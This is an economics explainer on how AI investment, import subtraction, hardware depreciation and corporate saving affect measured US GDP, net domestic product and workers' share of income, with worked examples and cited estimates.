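The standard also keeps its general rule for valuing transactions. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Update of the 2008 SNA*, the rule uses the value at which people exchange things, or could exchange them, for cash. When AI companies charge explicit prices, the rule is easier to apply to AI than to banking because no one has to choose a reference rate. But a business can overpay for an AI service that doesn't help it, just as it can for a loan.

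Columbia Business School compares AI with the American housing boom of 2002 to 2006. Rising household debt funded a surge in construction, and GDP growth looked strong even as loan quality worsened. Debt is now funding AI investment whose returns are also uncertain. That spending adds to GDP when it happens, whatever the assets are later worth.

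## Business investment in AI as a source of GDP growth

Using the same American statistics for 2025, some economists attributed nearly all GDP growth to investment in AI, others about a fifth, and others almost none. They disagreed mainly because only some subtracted imported hardware, and because they counted different purchases as AI investment. Even a correct figure for AI's share of growth can't show how much smaller the economy would have been without AI, or whether households will benefit.

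### Calculating a contribution

Statisticians calculate how much one type of spending contributes to GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate. Suppose GDP is $1,000 and firms raise their spending on AI equipment from $40 to $50. That spending was 4 percent of GDP and grew 25 percent, so it contributes 1 percentage point. If GDP grows 2 percent, AI seems to account for half the growth.

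Now suppose that $7.50 of the extra $10 is spent on servers imported from Mexico. Subtracting those imports leaves a net contribution of 0.25 percentage points, or an eighth of the growth. The subtraction only removes foreign production from the investment figure, although economists often call it a "drag" from imports.

American growth figures need a refinement, because they give the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring. Three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, use this approximation:

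C = s<sub>0</sub> × 4g + s<sub>1</sub> × (A − 4G)

- C is the contribution in percentage points.
- s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> are the component's shares of GDP in the previous quarter and the current one.
- g is the component's growth over the quarter after inflation, and G is GDP's.
- A is GDP growth at an annual rate, with compounding.

If a component makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 5 percent in a quarter, the first term is 4% × 20, or 0.8 points. The second term divides the effect of compounding among the components. If GDP grows by 1 percent in the quarter, its annual rate is 4.06 percent instead of 4, and the component's share is 4 percent of the extra 0.06 points, or about 0.002 points.

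Subtracting imports takes more guesswork, because the trade figures for computers include laptops for households as well as servers for data centres. Soto and colleagues multiply the figures by the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, they count 60 percent of its computer imports.

### From 92 percent to zero

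In the first half of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of American GDP but 92 percent of its growth, according to a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman reported in Fortune (2025). These categories include ordinary office computers and software, and the calculation does not subtract imports.

Slow growth also made the percentage look large. Official figures at the time showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and growing at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. The current figures are 0.1 and 4 percent, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. If the investment figures hadn't changed, that spending would now account for about 72 percent of growth.

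Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from the same broad categories. This reduced the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that it averaged around 20 percent of growth over the three quarters, although the share calculated from their rounded figures is closer to 15 percent.

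Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, went further, saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, Gizmodo reported. Futurism quotes him explaining that most AI equipment comes from abroad. The gap between his figure and the Italian estimate is small, and software, much of which American firms write themselves, could explain it. Official data on hardware alone fit his account. Information-processing equipment added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025 before subtracting imports, according to *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. Final sales of computers, listed separately on FRED, contributed 0.01 points, about what one would expect if imports cancelled nearly all the purchases.

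Subtracting imports may remove too much. When an American company designs a chip and a Taiwanese company makes it, part of the server's price pays for American design. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that GDP will leave out that income if statisticians don't record it fully as an export of services. Goldman Sachs analysts found a similar gap by starting from company revenues instead of the national accounts. They estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Even the larger figure is only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

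Counting value added by industry gives an even higher number. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of growth over the two quarters. But this includes everything those industries sell, most of which has no particular connection to AI.

### Estimates for 2026

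Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026. This is after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. In the previous quarter, the same types of spending contributed 0.75 points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after.

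| Contribution to growth at annual rates, percentage points | AI-related investment, net of imports | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2025, second quarter | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 2025, third quarter | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 2026, first quarter | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first three rows come from Carpinelli and colleagues. The last two combine the Federal Reserve estimates with consumption figures from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), so the definition of AI investment changes after the third row. Household consumption contributed more to growth than AI investment in every quarter, and over three times as much in total. The comparison somewhat overstates households' relative contribution, because the consumption figures still include imported clothes, cars and phones. J.P. Morgan's claim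 that AI spending was "outpacing the US consumer" was based on figures that included imports for both AI spending and consumption.

Growth then picked up to 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), well above the first estimate of 3.4 percent. The release lists investment first among the causes, ahead of consumer and government spending. Brown attributes part of the upward revision to the AI build-out. Spending by households and private investors, excluding inventories, grew faster, at 5.8 percent, but that measure includes spending on imports, which also rose. The release does not report AI separately, so estimating its share of the 4.3 percent would require a calculation like the one Soto and colleagues made.

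Estimates of the import share still differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, documents a sharp rise in data-centre investment. According to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the paper estimates that about half of the spending goes on imports. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumes 75 percent, with close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communication equipment and 10 percent for construction.

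The share of AI investment that goes abroad depends on how much of the total is construction. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a typical AI training campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for property and power. At Furman's import rates for computers and construction, a little over 60 percent of that money would go abroad.

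### What would have happened without AI

AI's contribution to growth is the amount recorded in the accounts. Without AI, growth might have fallen by less than that amount, because the money, electricity and workers might have gone to something else. When Furman published the 92 percent figure, he warned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. He thought, very roughly, that the extra growth elsewhere might have made up for half of what AI provided.

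He has since tried to answer the question with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers, communication equipment and data centres had risen above its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He simulated the economy with and without this extra spending. Of the extra spending, about 1 percent of GDP went on imported equipment. The rest created work for American firms, but because the economy was already close to full employment, the simulated central bank raised interest rates, which reduced other investment.

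On this calculation, the total effect of the build-out since mid-2024 was to make GDP only 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been and unemployment 0.1 percentage points lower. The five quarterly contributions in the table add up to about 0.5 percent of GDP once converted from annual rates, but they also include software.

Furman calls this one model, not the definitive truth, and he leaves out any productivity gains from AI. But private investment outside computers, communication equipment and data centres did fall, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Adjusted for costs, spending on factories fell by 22 percent in a year, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. AI may not have caused all of this, since offices had been losing tenants to remote work for years. Still, data centres compete with other projects for power and equipment. 金融界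 reports that delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five.

AI can also raise GDP through share prices, and the national accounts may understate this effect. People spend more when their shares rise, and statisticians record the extra spending as household consumption without linking it to AI. The economists Bigot and Espic estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each additional dollar of share wealth, and that this spending explains about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). At that rate, rising share prices would have had to add nearly $8 trillion to household wealth to produce that much spending.

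Not all of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 was due to AI, but seven companies prominent in the AI build-out account for about two-fifths of it. Including the stock market boom doubles Furman's estimate of AI's effect on GDP, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

This consumption is real, though it goes mostly to people who were already well off. The richest fifth of Americans by income own more than 85 percent of the country's shares, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The consumption could also reverse if share prices fell. At 2.7 cents per dollar, a $3 trillion fall would cut household spending by about $81 billion, or just under 0.4 percent. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, project substantial falls in consumption if the S&P 500 drops by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

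### Investment as deferred consumption

Investment is normally deferred consumption, so a high share of it is not in itself a sign that an economy has stopped serving people.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which households consume 80 and firms invest 20. For three years it moves 5 from consumption to investment, so households get 75. The new machines then raise output to 105. If investment returns to 20, households get 85, recover what they gave up within three years and are better off from then on. But if firms invest the extra output too, raising investment to 30, households still get 75. The accounts for the first three years are the same in both cases. A high investment share is therefore evidence of decoupling only if consumption never rises as a result, and an economy can invest heavily for decades before anyone can be sure, as the long debate over China's growth illustrates.

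US households don't seem to have given up much consumption so far. Consumption was 68.1 percent of GDP at the start of 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and 67.8 percent a year later, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024). In the third quarter of 2026, it was $22.3 trillion at an annual rate, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026). That is still about two-thirds of the GDP implied by Furman's figures, though those figures are too rounded to show a change of about one percentage point.

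After inflation, consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew by about 2.2 percent. Household consumption was therefore keeping up with output, at least in total.

By Furman's figures, private investment has risen from about 18 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to between 18 and 19 percent. AI investment rose by about 1.3 percentage points, but a fall in other investment offset roughly half of that. So far, AI investment seems to have displaced investment in factories and offices more than household consumption. Households may be worse off later if the factories that weren't built would have made things they wanted.

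There is little evidence yet that the deferred consumption has begun. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but so far they find only small ones, and they attribute most of the recent improvement in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. But a few years is a short time for such a technology. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. Later research found that consumers gained a lot from online shopping alone. This precedent makes a delayed payoff from AI plausible, but most people who benefited from the internet still had wages to spend, which may not be true of AI.

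Households could also have to wait longer to benefit. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, which is a larger share of the economy than the American canal, railway or highway booms took. Canals and railways could be used for generations, but most of the money for an AI campus goes on computing equipment with a much shorter life. Firms will have to use part of any future output to replace that equipment before households can consume the rest.

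## Depreciation of AI hardware and the gap between gross and net product

GDP includes everything that firms spend on new chips, even when the chips only replace worn-out ones. Net domestic product (NDP) leaves out replacement by subtracting depreciation, the loss in value of existing capital:

NDP = GDP − depreciation

Net domestic product (NDP) differs from GDP in counting only net investment, which is investment minus depreciation. An economy could consume its whole NDP and keep its capital intact, but if it consumed its whole GDP, it would have nothing left to replace machines with.

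### A chip that lasts four years

Suppose a firm buys $100 of chips at the start of every year, and each chip loses a quarter of its original value a year. Households in the same economy consume $900 a year, and prices don't change.

| Dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross investment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Depreciation | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Net investment | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
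| Value of chips at year end | 75 | 125 | 150 | 150 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| NDP | 975 | 950 | 925 | 900 |

From the fourth year on, the firm spends $100 a year just to keep its stock of chips at $150. If it had bought buildings that last 40 years, depreciation in the fourth year would be only $10. Depreciation would eventually reach $100 too, but by then the firm would own buildings worth $1,950.

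Depreciation lags behind spending, so much of the cost of hardware bought during a boom is deducted only later. Suppose the firm doubles its spending each year, from $100 to $800 in the fourth year, and then holds it there. Net investment rises from $75 to $425 during the boom, and depreciation never exceeds 47 percent of spending. Three years after spending levels off, depreciation reaches $800 and net investment falls to zero.

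### Weitzman's theorem

The American economist Martin Weitzman gave a deeper reason to prefer the net figure. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, proved that under certain conditions net product summarises all the consumption an economy will ever provide:

Y(t) = C(t) + p(t)I(t) = ρ ∫<sub>t</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρ(s−t)</sup> C(s) ds

Here Y is net product, C is consumption, I is net investment, p is the price of capital measured in consumption goods, and ρ is the interest rate. The integral is the present value of consumption from now on. Multiplying it by ρ converts it to a constant yearly amount. At an interest rate of 5 percent, for example, a present value of $2,000 becomes $100 a year.

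Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, derives the result for an economy with one consumption good and one type of capital. The argument has four steps:

1. Owning capital must pay as well as lending money. What a unit of capital earns in a year, plus any change in its price, therefore equals ρp.
2. Competitive firms move capital between making consumption goods and making more capital until both uses are worth the same. Adding I units of capital then raises the value of output by I times what each unit earns, however firms divide them.
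3. Net product also changes when the price of capital changes. Adding this to the extra earnings gives a total increase of ρpI, which is the interest on net investment. Since pI = Y − C, net product grows by ρ(Y − C).
4. Solving this equation forward in time gives Weitzman's formula, as long as net product doesn't grow faster than the interest rate forever.

For example, take two economies that each have a GDP of 110, consume 80 and invest 30, with an interest rate of 5 percent. One loses 10 to depreciation, so its NDP is 100. Its net investment of 20 earns 1 a year, which lets it consume 80 this year and 101 in every later year. That path is worth 2,100 today (80 + 101/0.05), the same as consuming 100 every year starting now. The other economy relies on short-lived chips and loses 30 to depreciation, so its NDP is 80, which is the most it can consume each year without running down its capital.

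### Where the theorem breaks down

Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, call the absence of technical progress by far the most restrictive assumption. If progress makes future workers more productive without anyone having to invest, net product understates future consumption. They calculate the necessary correction, as a fraction of net product, as

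θ = ν(1 − rκ) / (r − ν)

where ν is the yearly growth in labour productivity due to progress, r is the rate of return, and κ is the ratio of all capital, including skills and natural resources, to net product. With rough American values of 1.5 percent, 4 percent and 8, θ is 41 percent. The correction is very sensitive to the rate of progress. It would be about 10 percent if ν were 0.5 percent and 113 percent if ν were 2.5 percent, so NDP could greatly understate what lies ahead if AI speeds up progress.

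Unforeseen progress can also make existing capital worth less. If a much better chip appears next year, the chips firms bought this year will lose value faster than expected, and this year's estimate of net investment will turn out to have been too high.

Market prices can also be misleading, and pollution often has no price. If investors overestimate the demand for AI, they may pay $100 for a chip that will add only $40 to future consumption, but NDP includes the full price in the year they buy it. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins, whereas Weitzman's model assumes perfect competition.

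The theorem also treats the population as a single consumer. If the owners of data centres consume $20 more in total and everyone else consumes $10 less in total, NDP rises by $10 even though most people are worse off.

Even where the conditions hold, statisticians have to use the right price index to adjust for inflation. Official figures adjust investment using the prices of investment goods. *Productivity versus welfare* (Oulton, 2002) explains that Weitzman's measure instead divides all of NDP by an index of consumer prices. Suppose firms add 10 chips at $10 each one year and 20 chips at $5 each the next, while consumer prices stay the same. Official real net investment doubles, but in Weitzman's measure it stays at $100, because that measure values the chips by how much consumption people would give up for them.

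Some economists reject net product as a measure of welfare. Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, calls the claim that it measures welfare "simply false" on some interpretations and very hard to apply on others. He prefers a comprehensive measure of wealth, which values all of an economy's capital by its contribution to well-being. Asheim (2006), in *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?*, finds that growth in net product can show whether welfare is rising over time, but only if the accounts cover every kind of capital, including the environment, and statisticians use consumer prices to adjust for inflation.

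Official NDP meets neither of Asheim's requirements. It is still a better guide to welfare than GDP, because GDP counts the replacement of worn-out chips as a gain and none of these objections justifies doing so.

### Official depreciation rates

The 2025 SNA's preferred version of NDP for measuring growth also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. The previous edition recorded depletion as a change in the volume of assets, not as a cost of production (Singh 2024, *2025 SNA*). The new treatment will lower NDP most in countries that depend on oil, minerals or other natural resources.

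Depreciation is harder to measure than most of GDP because firms don't pay anyone for it. BEA has to estimate how quickly each type of asset loses value. Wherever possible, BEA uses prices from second-hand markets. These suggest that most assets lose a roughly constant percentage of their remaining value each year:

Depreciation rate = declining-balance rate / service life

The declining-balance rate determines how much of an asset's loss in value comes early. If BEA assigned a computer a rate of 2 and a service life of five years, the computer would lose 40 percent of its remaining value each year. A $100 computer would be worth $60 after one year and $36 after two.

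Giandrea, Meyer and Powers, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warn that the official depreciation rates for equipment and structures rest mainly on research from the early 1980s and may be out of date. That research had the most data on assets such as tractors, trucks, metalworking machinery and commercial buildings, which have little in common with AI chips.

For now, assuming the wrong service life for computers would not change NDP much. American firms invested $271 billion in computers and related equipment in 2025, up from $179 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026). If the 2025 purchases lose their value evenly over six years, they add about $45 billion a year to depreciation. If they lose it over three years, they add about $90 billion a year. The difference is less than 0.2 percent of NDP, though it would grow with each further year of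 heavy spending.

### How long AI chips keep their value

Companies choose what service lives to assume for their hardware when they calculate profits, and their assumptions differ. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon reported shortening the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because of rapid progress in AI, while Meta reported lengthening the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years.

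These choices can greatly change reported profits. Suppose a company pays $120 million for chips that earn $50 million a year after running costs. If it assumes the chips will last six years, it deducts $20 million of depreciation each year and reports a yearly profit of $30 million. If it assumes three years, it deducts $40 million and reports $10 million. If the chips turn out to be useless after three years, a company that assumed six years will have reported $90 million in profits and will then have to write off $60 million.

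Carpinelli and colleagues describe investors' concern that companies deduct too little for depreciation of their AI hardware. Better chips arrive constantly, and the heat inside AI servers may make chips fail sooner. If the deductions are too small, companies' profits and share prices could be too high until they record the loss. Net domestic product doesn't depend on the companies' choices, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis applies its own depreciation rates.

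The three economists think some of this worry is overstated, because a new AI data centre can earn back its cost in about a year. They base this on a rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers, which holds 72 AI chips and costs about $3 million. Its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling brings the total to $4.5 million. In October 2025, cloud companies charged $756 to $1,152 an hour for such a rack, or $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs come to $190,000.

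At the lowest of those prices, an owner who rented out the rack all year would recover the cost in about eight months. The estimate of a year leaves room for overheads, idle time, broken chips and discounts for long contracts, none of which the economists could measure precisely. The payback time depends heavily on how much of the list price the owner really collects:

| Share of the lowest list price collected | Yearly rent minus running costs | Years to recover $4.5 million |
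|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.4 million | 0.7 |
| 71% | $4.5 million | 1.0 |
| 50% | $3.1 million | 1.4 |
| 20% | $1.1 million | 4.0 |

Rents this high probably won't last. If a data centre earned back its cost in a year and then ran for several more, companies would keep building until rents fell. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity is supporting the industry's margins. The price for the newest rack is also a poor guide to what that rack will earn when it is four years old, which determines its depreciation.

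Companies can move old chips to less demanding tasks when newer ones take over the hardest work. Chips may also be improving more slowly than before, which would give companies less reason to replace them. Recent prices favour using chips for longer too, because an old chip keeps more of its value when its replacement is expensive. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) report in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that computer and semiconductor prices are now rising after decades of decline.

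A quick payback protects investors, but the hardware still has to be replaced. If a $4.5 million rack lasts four years, the economy has to spend more than $1.1 million a year on replacing it. Carpinelli and colleagues consider this replacement cost the more robust concern. They expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over the long run, because a permanent rise in demand for computing requires permanently high spending on replacements.

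### American GDP and NDP since 2025

The table compares GDP growth with growth rates calculated from FRED's *Real net domestic product* (2026). All the figures predate BEA's September 2026 revision, which raised GDP growth in early 2025.

| Growth at annual rates, percent | GDP | NDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| 2025, second quarter | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 2025, third quarter | 4.4 | 4.5 |
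| 2025, fourth quarter | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Over the four quarters, GDP grew by 2.0 percent and NDP by 1.7 percent. The gap varied because depreciation grows steadily while GDP doesn't. Private depreciation grew at an annual rate of 3 to 4 percent after inflation throughout 2025, according to FRED's *Real Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026). NDP grows faster than GDP when GDP growth exceeds that rate, and more slowly when GDP growth falls below it, because depreciation then takes a larger share of GDP. From the third quarter to the fourth, GDP rose by $29 billion while NDP fell by $9 billion, both at annual rates and in 2017 prices.

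AI hardware can explain only a little of this gap. Total depreciation was $314 billion higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation, according to FRED's *Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026). If computers last four years, the $92 billion rise in spending on them added about $23 billion to depreciation. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, depreciation rose by about 6 percent for both equipment and software and 5.5 percent for structures, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026). If AI chips had been the main cause, depreciation should have risen noticeably faster for equipment than for the other two.

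The computer boom of the 1990s raised the same concern about short-lived assets. Oulton found that growth in American GDP and in Weitzman's version of NDP sped up by the same amount after 1995. Net investment grew faster than gross investment, and depreciation stayed flat as a share of GDP. Steep falls in computer prices probably helped keep that share flat by making old machines cheaper to replace.

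That precedent may be less reassuring now that chip prices are rising. Business depreciation rose by 8.9 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Domestic Business; Consumption of Fixed Capital, Equipment, Software, and Structures* (2026), while GDP rose by 6.5 percent, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Neither figure adjusts for inflation, so part of the rise in depreciation reflects the higher cost of replacing the same assets.

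Imports make the test stricter for the United States, which buys most of its computing equipment abroad. Imported chips add nothing to GDP when a firm buys them, but if they cost $100 and last four years, their depreciation takes $25 a year off NDP. They raise American NDP only if they add more than $25 a year to GDP.

Depreciation could rise much further when the build-out slows. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply that computing equipment for AI will cost about 2.4 percent of GDP a year until 2032. If spending levelled off at that rate and the equipment lasted four years, all of it would eventually go on replacements. Total American depreciation, from houses to software, is now about 16 percent of GDP.

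## Corporate saving and income that does not reach households

Households don't receive all of net domestic product. Companies keep some of it as corporate saving, the profit left after they have paid taxes, interest and dividends. If AI companies earned much of a country's income and put all their profits into more machines, that money would count as corporate saving and not as household income.

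### From value added to saving

Suppose a cloud computing company has value added of $100. The national accounts follow the money until only the company's own saving is left:

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Value added | 100 |
| Pay and benefits | −45 |
| Taxes on production, such as property tax | −5 |
| Depreciation | −20 |
| Interest | −4 |
| Tax on profits | −6 |
| Profit after tax | 20 |
| Dividends | −8 |
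| Corporate saving | 12 |

Households get at most $57 directly (pay, interest and dividends), and less if some of the lenders and shareholders are foreign. The government gets $11, some of which may reach households later as pensions or schooling. The company doesn't pay depreciation to anyone, so it has $32 to invest without borrowing, which economists call gross saving.

### Retained profits, dividends and buybacks

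Suppose the company has 100 shares worth $2 each, a price that reflects the $20 of after-tax profit it holds in cash. It could keep the $20, pay it all out as a dividend, or use it to buy back ten shares.

| Dollars | Keeps the profit | Pays a dividend | Buys back shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate saving | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Household income from the company's shares | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Cash shareholders receive | 0 | 20 | 20 |
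| Value of the remaining shares | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Shareholders' cash and shares together | 200 | 200 | 200 |

GDP is the same in every column, and so is shareholders' wealth. Household income differs because statisticians treat a buyback as a swap of one asset for another, like the sale of a house. They also leave gains from rising share prices out of income. If enthusiasm for AI lifts the price from $2 to $3, the owners are $100 richer, but household income doesn't change.

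American statisticians don't count capital gains as income, but they subtract the tax on those gains when they calculate disposable income. In the buyback column, if the people who sold their shares owe $2 of tax on their gains, household disposable income falls by $2 in the year they receive $20 for the shares.

A switch from dividends to buybacks can also raise measured corporate saving and lower measured household saving. If a company pays out its $20 profit as a dividend and shareholders spend it, corporate and household saving are both zero. If the company uses the $20 to buy back shares and shareholders spend the proceeds, corporate saving is $20 and household saving is minus $20, so national saving is still zero.

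Corporate saving overstates how much income is unavailable to people, at least to those who own shares. People without shares get none of these retained profits. Some economists account for this by assigning the profits to individual owners.

### The global rise since 1980

Using national accounts from many countries and data on individual firms, Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2017) found in *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* that corporate saving grew from less than 10 percent of global GDP around 1980 to nearly 15 percent in the 2010s. Household saving funded most of the world's investment in the early 1980s, but by the time they wrote, corporate saving funded nearly two-thirds of it. According to NBER's summary of the paper, also titled *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (2017), the rise occurred in most industries and countries, while household saving declined.

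Companies' share of the world's investment did not rise to match their extra saving. As a group, they went from borrowing from the rest of the economy to lending to it, and Chen and colleagues connect the extra saving with larger cash holdings and more share buybacks. If firms produced mainly to build more machines for themselves, one would expect their investment to have grown along with their saving.

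The extra saving came from higher profits, as labour's share of income fell. To explain the higher profits, the three economists built a model in which real interest rates, the price of investment goods and corporate taxes all decline, and it produced changes about as large as those in the data. Lower interest and taxes directly raise a company's saving. If the cloud company's interest fell from $4 to $2 and its tax from $6 to $3, its saving would rise from $12 to $17 with no change in its output.

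Cheaper machines work through wages. In an earlier paper, Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *Declining Labor Shares and the Global Rise of Corporate Saving*, used a standard production function in which

capital income / labour income = A × (r/w)<sup>1−σ</sup>

Here r is the cost of using capital, w is the wage, A is a constant, and σ measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60 percent and capital becomes 20 percent cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 1.25, firms buy enough extra machines that labour's share falls to 58.7 percent. If σ is 0.75, they buy only a few more, and labour's share rises to 61.3 percent. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the rise in saving. Even a model that matches the size of the change in labour's share can't rule out other causes,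 such as weaker unions.

The same model depends on frictions that make it costly to move money between companies and their shareholders, such as dividend taxes and the cost of issuing new shares. Without such frictions, shareholders would save less whenever their companies saved more, and it wouldn't matter who did the saving.

*The Rise in Corporate Saving and Cash Holding in Advanced Economies*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper, documents the trend in both national totals and firms' own accounts.

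Multinational companies complicate the country figures by moving profits to places with low taxes. Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 and corporate saving of $50, and one of its companies transfers a patent to a foreign subsidiary, then pays the subsidiary $30 a year to use it. GDP at home falls to $970, although the company's employees do the same work in the same place. Corporate saving at home does not fall, because SNA rules treat profit kept by a foreign subsidiary as income of its parent, reinvested abroad. Instead, it rises by any tax the company avoids. If the tax rate is 21 percent at home and 10 percent abroad, corporate saving goes from 5 to about 5.5 percent of GDP. If the parent also moves its headquarters abroad, its retained profits count as the new country's income even when the shareholders live elsewhere, which is one reason Ireland publishes an adjusted measure of national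 income.

### Pay and profits in the United States

American employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDP measured by adding up incomes) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. They are on course to receive less than half over a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

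Other measures of labour's share are higher but have also been falling. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 52.8 percent for the second quarter, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since 1947. The Bureau's measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. *As profits of bosses, banks soar, workers suffer falling wages, persistent inflation* (2026), an article in the socialist weekly The Militant that draws on the Financial Times, puts workers' share of national income at 60 percent and companies' share at 18 percent.

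Workers receive 60 percent of national income but 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, mostly because national income excludes depreciation. Subtracting depreciation from gross domestic income raises their share from 49.6 to about 59 percent. If short-lived AI chips raised depreciation from about 16 to 18 percent of GDP and workers still received 59 percent of the remainder, their share of gross domestic income would fall to 48.4 percent, with no gain to shareholders. But depreciation can't explain the whole decline in workers' share, because their 60 percent share of national income is also the lowest since the 1950s.

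Total pay can rise even when labour's share falls. GDP grew by 6 percent, before adjusting for inflation, in the year to the third quarter. If labour's share had fallen by one percentage point over that year, total pay would still have risen by almost 4 percent. That would have roughly matched the 3.8 percent rise in consumer prices in the year to October reported in BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

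Profits grew much faster. Profits before tax ran at an annual rate of $4.71 trillion in the second quarter, compared with $4.03 trillion for 2025 as a whole, according to BEA's *Corporate Profits*. BEA reports a further rise of $206 billion in the third quarter, which brings profits to about 15 percent of GDP. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that after-tax profits were 12.2 percent of GDP, up from 10.7 percent in late 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. He estimates that the increase since 2000 is worth $15,400 a year per household.

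AI is probably only part of the reason. Baker finds that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in the information industry, but they also rose by 292 percent in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590 percent in fossil fuels. He blames market concentration, weaker unions, stronger patents and lower corporate taxes. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, gives similar reasons and adds tariffs and lower interest costs, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). He expects some of these factors to weaken.

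American companies kept $1.41 trillion of their after-tax profits, at an annual rate, in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Corporate business* (2026). That was 12.5 percent more than a year earlier and between 4 and 5 percent of GDP. Shareholders didn't necessarily receive much of the growth in profits as dividends. *US Corporate Profits Revised Higher in Q3* (Gabriel, 2026) reports that undistributed profits rose by 14.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while dividends rose by 0.1 percent.

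The growth rate of retained profits depends heavily on how they are defined. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, they rose by 13 percent in FRED's basic series. In FRED's *GDI* (2026), which leaves out profits from abroad and adjusts for inventories and depreciation, they rose by 48 percent. Part of the gap may come from a tax change in July 2025, when Congress let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which lowers the profits they report for tax. BEA's adjustment instead spreads the cost over the equipment's life.

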